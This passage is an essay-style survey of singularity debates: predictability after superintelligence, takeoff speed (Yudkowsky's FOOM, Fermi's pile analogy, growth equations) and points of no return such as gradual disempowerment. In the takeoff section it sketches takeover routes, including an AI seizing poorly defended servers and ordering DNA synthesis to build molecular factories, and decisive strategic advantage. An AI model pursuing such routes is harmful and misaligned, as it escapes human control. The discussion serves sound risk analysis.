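Bostrom went further than Yudkowsky by suggesting specific predictions. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, much of which Yampolskiy quotes, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, a competitor that kept wasting its resources would tend to lose them to others.

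He also proposed a way to predict much more. People will build the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. For each value, there is a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours. Bostrom called these states attractors and expected the world to settle into one of them.

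This turns a question about an alien mind into one about human beings, which helps only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intended. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it different ones. He also saw that the future might still be hard to predict even if the machine's values were known. Someone certain that the universe would end up with as much pleasure as possible would still have to work out which arrangement of matter achieves that. The prediction about colonising space is less sensitive to mistakes in the machine's values, because more matter and energy would help with most goals, but it could still fail for a machine whose goal was small and local.

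The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He argued that an event is predictable to some degree if we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

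Nielsen preferred to rule out possibilities using the laws of physics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no intelligence will send signals faster than light. Working out the consequences of known laws can also rule out possibilities. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s.

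Vinge accepted part of this. He recalled once claiming, or having a character claim, that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

One objection is that present-day physics may be wrong. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were the same species, and that there is little reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But new theories have to agree with old ones wherever people have tested the old ones well. Einstein's account of gravity gives almost the same planetary orbits as Newton's. Arbital considers it a secure prediction that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical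 reagents. Surprises are more likely in subjects that people understand poorly, and Arbital names human psychology as one.

The larger weakness is that the secure predictions are seldom the ones people need. You can't infer whether governments will survive from the fact that nothing will travel faster than light, for example. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were arguably "not so interesting". He was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since forecasters struggle to predict these even in existing societies.

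Hal Finney argued on the Extropians email list (1998) that crude predictions can still be valuable. He was responding to the common claim that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. Finney replied that an insect's behaviour contains a simple model of its surroundings, and that this model often works on humans. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and some butterflies escape capture as a result. Fleas and cockroaches have benefited greatly from living alongside humans. However, the butterfly's model does not help it anticipate insecticide. Insects also evolved these responses over a great many generations of living among large animals, whereas people have had no such experience with superintelligence.

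### Unpredictability and the reason to steer

Bostrom also objected to what the strong claim implies. He read it as saying that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible to get, not just missing at present. If so, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well. For example, a laboratory choosing between a careful design and a careless one has a reason to prefer the careful one only if it makes a good result more likely. If no one can have any information about results, the two designs are equally good bets.

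Someone who holds the strong claim therefore cannot also give advice about which kind of superintelligence to build. This consequence is discouraging, but it does not show that the claim is false. The claim still allows other advice, such as to delay the singularity, since a cautious person might prefer a world that people can partly predict to one they cannot predict at all.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions and to make things happen in ways "less inimical than others", though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the singularity limits prediction, because that freedom is useful only if some nudges have foreseeable effects.

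Bostrom's practical complaint was that unpredictability "really does tend to create a mental block". For the same reason, he proposed the word "horizon" in a 1997 post, hoping people would be less inclined to use it as an excuse to close their minds. He mentioned that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had given a similar warning in an after-dinner speech. Hanson also used the phrase "mental block", and said that many of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people for even attempting an analysis. He asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

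Vinge did not quite do that, but he replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself. He added that in a soft takeoff, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". This is hard to reconcile with a wall nobody can see through, because speculation could save lives only if some of it were better than guesswork.

### What was left of the wall

In the same replies, Vinge described a mild form of his view, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and called it "still very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said that a "more level-headed view" had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. One possibility was a creature whose conscious part was not much deeper than a human's but which had extraordinarily good intuition. He found this fairly easy to imagine because most of what happens in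 human minds is also unconscious.

Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found the new wording hard to object to. One reason is that the new wording claims much less about prediction. People can forecast things they do not understand, as the Babylonians did with eclipses, so progress could become harder to understand without every forecast becoming worse.

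Vinge did not want to call the event a horizon. He agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it as one, because a horizon recedes as you approach it. But the word reminded him of earlier technological changes, which people had absorbed because the human mind is flexible. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A horizon also implies that the same traveller arrives on the other side, which he doubted. He pointed out that a child develops from an embryo of a few cells, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that had crossed a horizon.

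His distinction matters because forecasts have failed badly before. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues that the singularity has already happened, as the industrial revolution. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, and even geniuses could not extrapolate it far ahead. If failed extrapolation is enough for a singularity, Shalizi is right. Vinge must also claim that the next failure will be deeper because the minds driving technological change will no longer be human, and he supports this with an analogy to apes.

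Suppose forecasters answer yes-or-no questions about the world ten years ahead, half of which turn out to be yes, and get 80 per cent right. If superintelligence puts an opaque wall across the future, their score drops to 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin, for any date after it arrives. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", so on his account the score would fall gradually as the dates became more distant. Vinge's restatement, "qualitatively less understandable", suggests a sudden drop to somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent, though he never said where.

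The drop would also vary with the subject. Answers about the speed of light should remain almost as accurate as before, and answers about what a superintelligence will do could remain good if people know its goals. The score might well fall to 50 for questions about what it will invent or how its institutions will work.

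## The singularity as an abrupt takeoff, perhaps within hours

The length of the takeoff partly determines how suddenly forecasts would fail. Writers who define the singularity by its abruptness usually imagine a short takeoff, and several have said it could be over within hours. That figure seems to have entered the discussion through a short story, and most of the reasoning for it came later.

### How the figure became hours

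Greg Bear's "Blood Music" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983 and became a novel two years later. A researcher engineers intelligent cells and injects himself with them, so the runaway happens in living tissue rather than a computer. In 1993 Vinge cited the story for its picture of "the major changes happening in a matter of hours", but he did not settle on one timescale. Just before this he wrote that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", and that developments people had expected in a million years would probably happen within a century.

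He thought the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, because each new intelligence could help to create the next on a shorter timescale. The trigger, he thought, might surprise even the researchers responsible, and he imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

In September 1998 Vinge told the Extropians mailing list which outcomes he would bet on, though he admitted that betting was foolish. His first choice was a very hard takeoff, which he expected to come from a great many small computing devices working together. His second was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The slower routes, in which people enhance their minds with computers or gradually merge with them, tied for third. He therefore thought a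 gradual singularity less likely than either extreme, and Yudkowsky later argued for much the same pattern.

The figure of "perhaps less than 100 hours" comes from the notes for Vinge's 2005 talk. As examples of soft takeoffs, he listed non-fiction books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and a novel by Charles Stross. His only example of a hard takeoff was "Blood Music". He suggested that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of some innocent experiment, as a marketing coup or at the climax of an arms race. He gave no calculation for the 100 hours, so the figure is little evidence of how fast a takeoff is likely to be.

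Yudkowsky had already given a much shorter estimate in his 1998 comment on Vinge's concept, where he divided the singularity into two stages. In the first, which could last a generation, the earliest superhuman minds speed up progress and disrupt society. The second begins when an AI that can rewrite itself takes off, and he thought it could take "a fraction of a second". On the mailing list that month, he said the singularity would come between one hour and one year after someone had a machine with superhuman scientific ability.

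By 2008, when he debated Hanson at length, Yudkowsky expected a rise that took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which he called "FOOM". In *What I Think If Not Why* (2008) he added that his argument would still work if the rise took two years, because he was mainly worried that one AI would get far ahead of everyone else, and two years might be enough for that. A commenter replied that if the world noticed such an AI after one year, people would have another year to destroy it. Another answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

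Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out what became a standard classification of takeoffs by speed. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and people might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, also lists his moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years. Different speeds allow different responses. A government could set up a new agency during a slow takeoff, but might not have time to hold a meeting during a fast one. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, also describes a fast takeoff as taking perhaps days or even hours.

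### Machine speed, copying and unused hardware

Yudkowsky gave most of his reasons for expecting such speed in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). One is that computers switch much faster than brains. A processor of the time ran through two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of 20 million to one. A rule of thumb in neuroscience is that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than about 100 sequential steps. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's huge number of neurons working in parallel mostly makes up for this slowness. If so, a well-designed program on a mid-sized cluster of computers could think much faster than a person.

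The ratio of 20 million is a poor estimate of how fast an AI would think, because a processor cycle is not a thought. One commenter objected that parallel processing contributes to what the brain can do, and that a chip with only a few processing units needs its high speed to make up for having so few. A much smaller ratio would still matter, though. At 1,000 times human speed, an AI would do about 11 years of thinking in 100 hours. Research also involves waiting for experiments and equipment, and Sandberg (2018) notes that communication has already reached its fundamental speed limit, although computing is still far from its own.

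Software can also spread to new hardware. Evolution took about five million years to make our ancestors' brains five times larger. Yudkowsky compared this with an AI expanding onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or earns enough money to rent a large number. This requires access to existing machines but no new idea about intelligence. Writers on takeoff call available but unused computing power a hardware overhang.

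How much the extra hardware helps depends on the software. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times as quick at improving itself, which would cut fifty years to five. The time would shrink to hours only if each improvement sped up the ones that followed. He expected this, partly because every better algorithm would now run on 10,000 times as much hardware.

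Extra copies of a mind may also be less useful than a bigger mind. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. Yudkowsky argued that a thousand scientists who have read a whole field between them cannot match one scientist who has read all of it and can connect the results. He concluded that enlarging a single AI could bring gains that people have never got from enlarging a team. We can learn little from human experience about how large those gains would be, because nobody has been able to enlarge a scientist's brain.

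Readers raised a more serious difficulty in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom suggests that a human-level AI that could read very fast would learn a great deal as soon as someone gave it access to the internet. One reader asked why it would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. The same applies to cheap hardware. If developers use each easy gain as soon as it becomes available, they leave little to drive a sudden rise. This largely happened with language models, which developers train on vast amounts of online text using some of the world's largest computing clusters.

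Another reader suggested that an ability might not work at all until the right method appears, and that all the unused resources would then become useful at once. The reader admitted that this replaces the overhang with a discontinuity that needs its own explanation.

Yudkowsky's main candidate for that discontinuity is the point at which an AI can do AI theory, by which he meant that it could rewrite the standard textbook on the subject, not just edit its own code. Human researchers set the pace until then, after which the AI can improve every part of the process that produced it. He also took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a slight hint that a few final changes to a mind can make a great difference. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* replies that it is grossly implausible for "one key insight" to be enough, given about sixty years of slow but steady AI research. That record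 is weak evidence against a single missing insight, because progress might have looked much the same until someone found it.

### The nuclear pile

A runaway requires each improvement to lead to others, not just a few sudden gains. Von Neumann described a threshold for something similar in machines that build other machines. He argued that machines below a certain complexity build simpler ones, while those above it can build machines more complex than themselves.

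Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains the threshold with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Adding bricks raises *k* because a neutron then has more chances to hit an atom before it leaves the pile.

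Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team put neutron-absorbing rods in the pile to hold the reaction back, then drew one out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. Before the last pull, Fermi predicted that it would keep climbing. The level doubled every two minutes and had increased about 16,000 times when the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

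The reaction grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the later breakdown of fission products. In the pile *k* was 1.0006, but without the delayed neutrons it was only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could not grow until they arrived. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate, or prompt, neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

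Whether a process runs away therefore depends on *k*, but its speed also depends on the delay between steps. An AI could use an improvement to its own software at once, so that improvement is like a prompt neutron. A better chip design is more like a delayed neutron, because someone has to manufacture the chip first. In Yudkowsky's "intelligence explosion", the quick improvements alone are enough to keep the process growing.

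Yudkowsky's example of such an explosion begins with an AI that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing time on other people's servers. It becomes able to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular factories. Yudkowsky says some of these laboratories deliver within 72 hours. A single order would use up most of Vinge's 100 hours, so a takeoff that short would have to happen almost entirely in software.

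Yudkowsky contrasts this with two milder cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. Suppose performance grows only with the logarithm of effort, so that a million units of work yield a performance of 6. If the AI uses those 6 units to improve itself, its performance rises to about 6.000003, and improvement effectively stops. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as Yudkowsky thinks it has been for the world economy. AI then raises economic growth gradually, and people have some chance to react.

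Yudkowsky adds that he does not intend an argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to say which layer of bricks would make the reaction self-sustaining, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI systems improve. An AI with a goal might also look for a way around an obstacle, whereas a pile of bricks does not push the control rod back out. The example does show that a reaction people can control may be very close to one they cannot. Someone who had only a graph of the pile's past neutron levels would not have known how close.

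### Generations, effort and difficulty

Chalmers's 2010 argument shows how much a case for superintelligence can leave open about speed. Chalmers restated it in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, with three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above the human level (AI+) soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI far above the human level (AI++) soon after.

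If nothing prevents any of these steps, AI++ will follow. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that people could eventually emulate a brain, and that evolution has already produced human intelligence. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. The third rests on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

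The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains in intelligence might shrink from one generation to the next and approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least a certain size. This answers the mathematical objection, but he accepted that critics can still question whether real machines would keep taking steps that large. Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce far greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson was ignoring timing, since IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years.

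Chalmers's own timescale for each "soon after" is decades. The proportionality thesis cannot justify a shorter one, because it does not specify how long a generation takes. If every machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, after 73 generations the latest machine is about 1,000 times as intelligent as the first. That takes 73 years if each generation takes a year, and 73 hours if each takes an hour.

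The term "recursive self-improvement" does not imply a speed either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for any process in which one AI helps to create the next, even if humans still do almost all the work. By that definition, the process has already begun, and human researchers largely set its pace.

Bostrom's approach includes time directly. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he describes the speed of improvement with a ratio:

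rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system's intelligence. If a laboratory doubles its effective effort and the work gets no harder, progress is twice as fast. If the work also becomes twice as hard, the pace stays the same. A fast takeoff therefore requires effort to rise steeply, or difficulty to stay low or fall.

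Bostrom expects effort to rise in two stages. First people put more resources into a promising project, and then the system becomes capable enough to do most of the work of improving itself. One participant in the reading group found this too vague, since the effort behind many projects increases all the time without any of them outgrowing the rest of the world. The participant wanted to know how large Bostrom expected the increase to be and when the system would contribute more than people.

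### When growth feeds on itself

The ratio becomes a growth equation once someone specifies how effort and difficulty change as the machine improves. A simple version is

dI/dt = cIᵖ

Here *I* is the machine's intelligence on some agreed scale, *t* is time, and dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence grows. The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further growth.

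Suppose the machine does all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to *I*. If the difficulty never changes, *p* is 1. If the difficulty doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel, so *p* is 0 and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the difficulty halves whenever intelligence doubles, *p* is 2.

Under this equation, each doubling of intelligence takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When *p* is below 1, doublings take longer and longer (about 1.4 times as long each time when *p* is ½), so intelligence keeps growing but does not explode.

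When *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, points out that this need not be dramatic. A savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. *Why AI may not foom* also compares self-improvement to compound interest, and says it matters a lot whether the doubling time is minutes or years. Exponential growth could still produce a takeoff within hours if *c* were large enough. A thousandfold rise in 100 hours needs a doubling every ten hours, about 1,750 times as fast as a doubling every two years.

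When *p* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the times add up to a finite total and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. If *I*₀ is the starting level, this takes 1/((p − 1)cI₀^(p−1)) units of time.

Yudkowsky thought the intermediate cases were unlikely. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and progress at a human pace is extremely improbable. In *Hard Takeoff*, he compared a soft takeoff to a keyhole that the law of diminishing returns would have to fit exactly.

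The equation only partly supports this. Doubling times are constant only if *p* is exactly 1, but a takeoff can also be gradual when *p* is close to 1. If the first doubling takes two years, a thousandfold rise takes about 28 years when *p* is 0.9, 20 years when it is 1 and 15 years when it is 1.1. When *p* is 2, the same rise takes just under four years. The range of values that produce a gradual takeoff is therefore wider than Yudkowsky's keyhole image suggests, although nobody knows which values of *p* are realistic or whether *p* would stay constant.

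Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the path of a hard takeoff, because feedback would amplify every bottleneck and lucky discovery. A commenter asked how he could then say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. He answered that an asteroid's exact path is difficult to predict, but you can still estimate the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth, and conclude that it will probably miss.

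He thought human timescales were a similarly small region. In *What I Think If Not Why* he measured time by how many sequential steps a two-gigahertz processor can take. A week allows about 10¹⁵ steps and a century about 10¹⁹, which he called a narrow window. But whether a factor of 10,000 is narrow depends on the range of plausible speeds. The window contains a tenth of them if they are spread evenly over 40 orders of magnitude, but half if they are spread evenly over only eight.

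The early stages are also likely to fall inside the window. Another commenter pointed out that humans will do all the work at first, possibly for many years, and that the machine will then depend for a time on a human economy to make its parts.

### The last 68 hours

The case where *p* is 2 shows how a process that lasts for years can appear to take hours. In Solomonoff's series, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, for a total of four years. The first nine doublings raise the machine to 512 times its starting level and take up almost all of that time. All later doublings, however many there are, fit into the last 4/512 of a year, or about 68 hours.

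| Level, compared with the start | Time left before the end date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years |
| 4 | 1 year |
| 48 | 1 month |
| 351 | 100 hours |
| 512 | 68 hours |
| 35,000 | 1 hour |
| 126 million | 1 second |

The level is always 4 divided by the number of years left, so the curve is smooth at every moment before the end date, including when 100 hours remain. "Hours" describes only its last stretch. One person could say that this takeoff lasts four years, another a month and another a second, and they would disagree only about when it began. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate this way, with a rise that might last hours or years, depending on when someone says it began, but not decades.

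The last stretch also depends on where growth stops, since no real machine can reach infinity. If growth stops at 100 times the starting level, the final and fastest doubling, from 50 to 100, takes about 15 days. If it stops at 1,024 times, the final doubling takes about 34 hours. Anyone using this curve to predict a takeoff within hours must therefore argue both that the feedback is strong and that the limit is high.

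This kind of takeoff also fits poorly with Vinge's claim that there would be no obvious precursors. Someone who tracked the machine's level would see it double after two years, then after another year, then six months, then three months. By the time only 100 hours remained, they would have had almost four years of warning.

People could still miss the warning if they checked only whether the machine had reached human level. Suppose human level is 351 times the level at which the process starts. The machine would then look inferior for nearly four years and pass humans about four days before the end. A commenter on *What I Think If Not Why* expected an AI on a similar curve to spend most of its rise looking a bit like ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and then briefly be a lovable celebrity like the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO before it was too late. Secrecy could also cause people to miss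 the warning, since outsiders cannot track a machine they do not know about.

However, a takeoff could surprise developers who are watching closely only if it came from a sudden jump rather than smooth feedback. Such a jump could come from finding a missing insight or putting a large stock of unused hardware to use.

Yudkowsky's view has moved in this direction. AISafety.info reports that he now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by humans may cause large leaps in capability before recursive self-improvement begins. For example, a laboratory might train a new system by a better method and find that it far surpasses the previous one, although no AI had redesigned itself. The doubling series would not describe that event. Its abruptness would depend on how much a single new system could improve on the one before it.

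## The singularity as a point of no return

The main reason to define the singularity by its permanence rather than its speed is that even a very sudden change matters less if people can undo it. Another reason is that the length of a takeoff depends on when people start the clock. On Solomonoff's doubling curve, the same takeoff could be said to last four years or 68 hours, but the last moment when anyone could have prevented the outcome is the same either way.

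A singularity of this kind would have to transform human affairs as well as be permanent, because many other changes in history are also permanent. Nobody can uninvent writing or the atomic bomb, and some permanent changes, such as the end of smallpox, are welcome. "Point of no return" can mean that people can no longer stop a process, can no longer undo its result, or have lost the influence to change what happens.

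### Too late to stop, to undo or to influence

Vinge describes an AI runaway "beyond any hope of control," meaning that people could not stop it. This would be true if machines went on improving themselves and nobody could cut their power. But the effects of an unstoppable process need not last. A skier who sets off an avalanche cannot halt it, for example, but a road crew may clear the snow within days.

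The great auk is an example of the reverse, where the process was easy to stop but its result was permanent. Hunters could have turned back at any moment before they killed the last known breeding pair in 1844.

People can also lose their influence long before anything else changes. Once the polls close, for example, campaigning can no longer affect an election, although nobody will know the result until hours later. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" in this sense in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argues that for someone planning a career in reducing AI risk, the important date is the day when such people can no longer reduce the risk significantly. That day might come years before any AI holds political power or the world economy starts doubling every four years.

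He gives three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still in a sealed system, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers will soon ignore warnings and release their own versions. In another, weak AI systems are earning so much money that the political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments will not take the risk seriously.

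People could still physically stop in all three cases. The company earning the money could switch its systems off tomorrow. But the people who want to stop can no longer make that happen, so a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense is always relative to a particular person or group. A group with more allies or more money might reach it later, or never.

The point of no return may be a gradual process. Kokotajlo accepts that influence could decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. If a group has a 40 per cent chance of changing the outcome today, and that chance shrinks by a tenth of its value every year, it will fall to 20 per cent after about six and a half years and to 10 per cent after about thirteen. Setting a date for the point of no return therefore requires choosing how small a chance counts as too late.

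*AI timelines and points of no return*, a discussion on LessWrong, concerns a related "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One objection in the discussion is that political will comes and goes, so its absence this year does not mean the loss is permanent. This is a good objection unless something prevents the will from coming back. Kokotajlo's persuasion tools might do that, and so might a growing dependence on AI that makes switching it off more expensive every year.

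### When removing the cause is not enough

Dependence of this kind could produce hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Shallow lakes are a common example. Fertiliser run-off can turn a clear lake murky and kill the plants that held down the mud. If farmers cut the run-off to its earlier level, the lake may stay murky because the plants are gone. They may have to cut the run-off much further to clear the lake.

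The lake has passed a tipping point, but people can still restore it. Hysteresis makes restoring the lake harder than tipping it was. This creates a point of no return only when restoration takes more resources than people have or are willing to use.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how this could happen to human skills. The model follows a quantity *z*, between 0 and 1, which represents people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems. They maintain it by exploring, which includes diagnosing faults, testing ideas and correcting their own mistakes. The amount of exploration is *s*, also between 0 and 1. AI that supplies ready answers reduces it:

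s = s₀ − αa

Here *a* is the intensity of AI use, *s*₀ is the amount of exploration without AI, and *α* measures how strongly AI displaces exploration. Capacity then changes according to

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term is the skill people gain from practice, and the second is the skill they lose through disuse. The constants *η* and *ρ* set the rates of gain and loss. Battu assumes that *γ* is greater than 1, which makes a skill harder to rebuild when little of it is left, because learners need mentors, routines and some existing competence.

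In Battu's illustrative version, *η* is 4, *ρ* is 1, *γ* is 2, *s*₀ is 0.85 and *α* is 0.6. With these values, each level of AI use has a stable capacity and a threshold. Capacity returns to the stable level if it is above the threshold and falls towards zero if it is below.

| AI use (*a*) | Stable capacity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
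| 1 | None above zero | None |

As AI use rises, the two levels approach each other and meet when *a* is about 0.583. Above that value, capacity falls towards zero wherever it started.

Suppose people go from no AI to full use and later give it up completely. If they give it up after four units of the model's time, capacity has fallen to about 0.10 but then recovers to 0.95. If they wait for six units, capacity has fallen to about 0.02 and keeps falling even without AI. The point of no return comes after about 5.1 units, when capacity drops below the threshold for recovery without AI. The stable level disappears well before that, so people still have time to turn back after passing the tipping point.

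The result depends heavily on the assumption about *γ*. Battu notes that capacity recovers smoothly if *γ* lies between 0 and 1. The sign of *α* matters just as much. An AI that suggests competing hypotheses and leaves people to judge them could increase exploration, which would raise capacity. Even after a collapse, a large enough programme of apprenticeship and retraining could lift people back over the threshold. The numbers are not estimated from data, so they illustrate how a trap could work but are not evidence that one is likely.

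*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion from another model with a threshold. It argues that a civilisation that had fully delegated a capability to AI, and then lost the AI, could not recover the capability through policy alone. Its biological parallel is *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87 per cent of its ancestral genome over 200 to 250 million years. The parallel is imperfect because people, unlike bacteria, keep books and recordings from which they could relearn what they had lost. They also developed most of their skills originally without anyone to teach them. Relearning might be too slow to help in an emergency, but that would not make the loss irreversible. In the model, a modest precaution also helps. When AI performance is 0.9 on the model's scale, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserves 92 per cent more human capability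 than the baseline.

### A sudden route and a slow one

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how an outcome could quickly become permanent. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to let it take complete control of the world. It could use that lead to form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and then stop any rival from catching up.

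The speed of the takeoff determines how large an advantage a head start gives. A project six months ahead of the next would be about 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In a hard takeoff, the leader could finish before the other project had started.

A very large advantage does not make an outcome permanent until someone uses it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not prevent the Soviet Union from building them. Bostrom discussed this case and thought an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back than a human government. For example, it might not have to worry about a mutiny among its staff. A decisive strategic advantage is also a point of no return only for those who lack it, because whoever holds it can still change course or give it up.

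In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route to a point of no return, which needs neither a sudden leap in capability nor an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always needed people to do the work. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

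If machines do the work better and more cheaply, companies and states no longer need people to do it. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that do not, and states face the same pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

They argue that the change would be irreversible because people would also lose the means to correct it. A strike cannot hurt a company that employs nobody, and a government with automated police has less to fear from an uprising. People also cannot simply use one institution to repair another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the market, but they then depend on the state for their living and no longer fund it through their work.

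People might not object while this was happening, because they could be getting richer. Suppose their share of the economy falls from 60 per cent to 12 per cent while the economy grows tenfold. Their income doubles even though their share of economic power falls by four-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford to live.

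They describe the loss as "effectively irreversible", but they think people can still intervene. Their proposals include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building faster democratic processes. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries have a strong reason to evade costly limits. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

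The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this scenario are too passive. All of its feedback loops make matters worse. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and that Europe, China and the United States are likely to take different paths.

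These examples are good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they would succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts from people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that workers will lose that power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Resistance could change the outcome while machines still depend on people, but might not a generation later. Jedlička also warns that suppressing an uprising may entrench the existing order for decades.

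He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. If enough of them believe that a point of no return is close, they may act in time to prevent it, which would make the forecast false. They might instead race to reach that point first.

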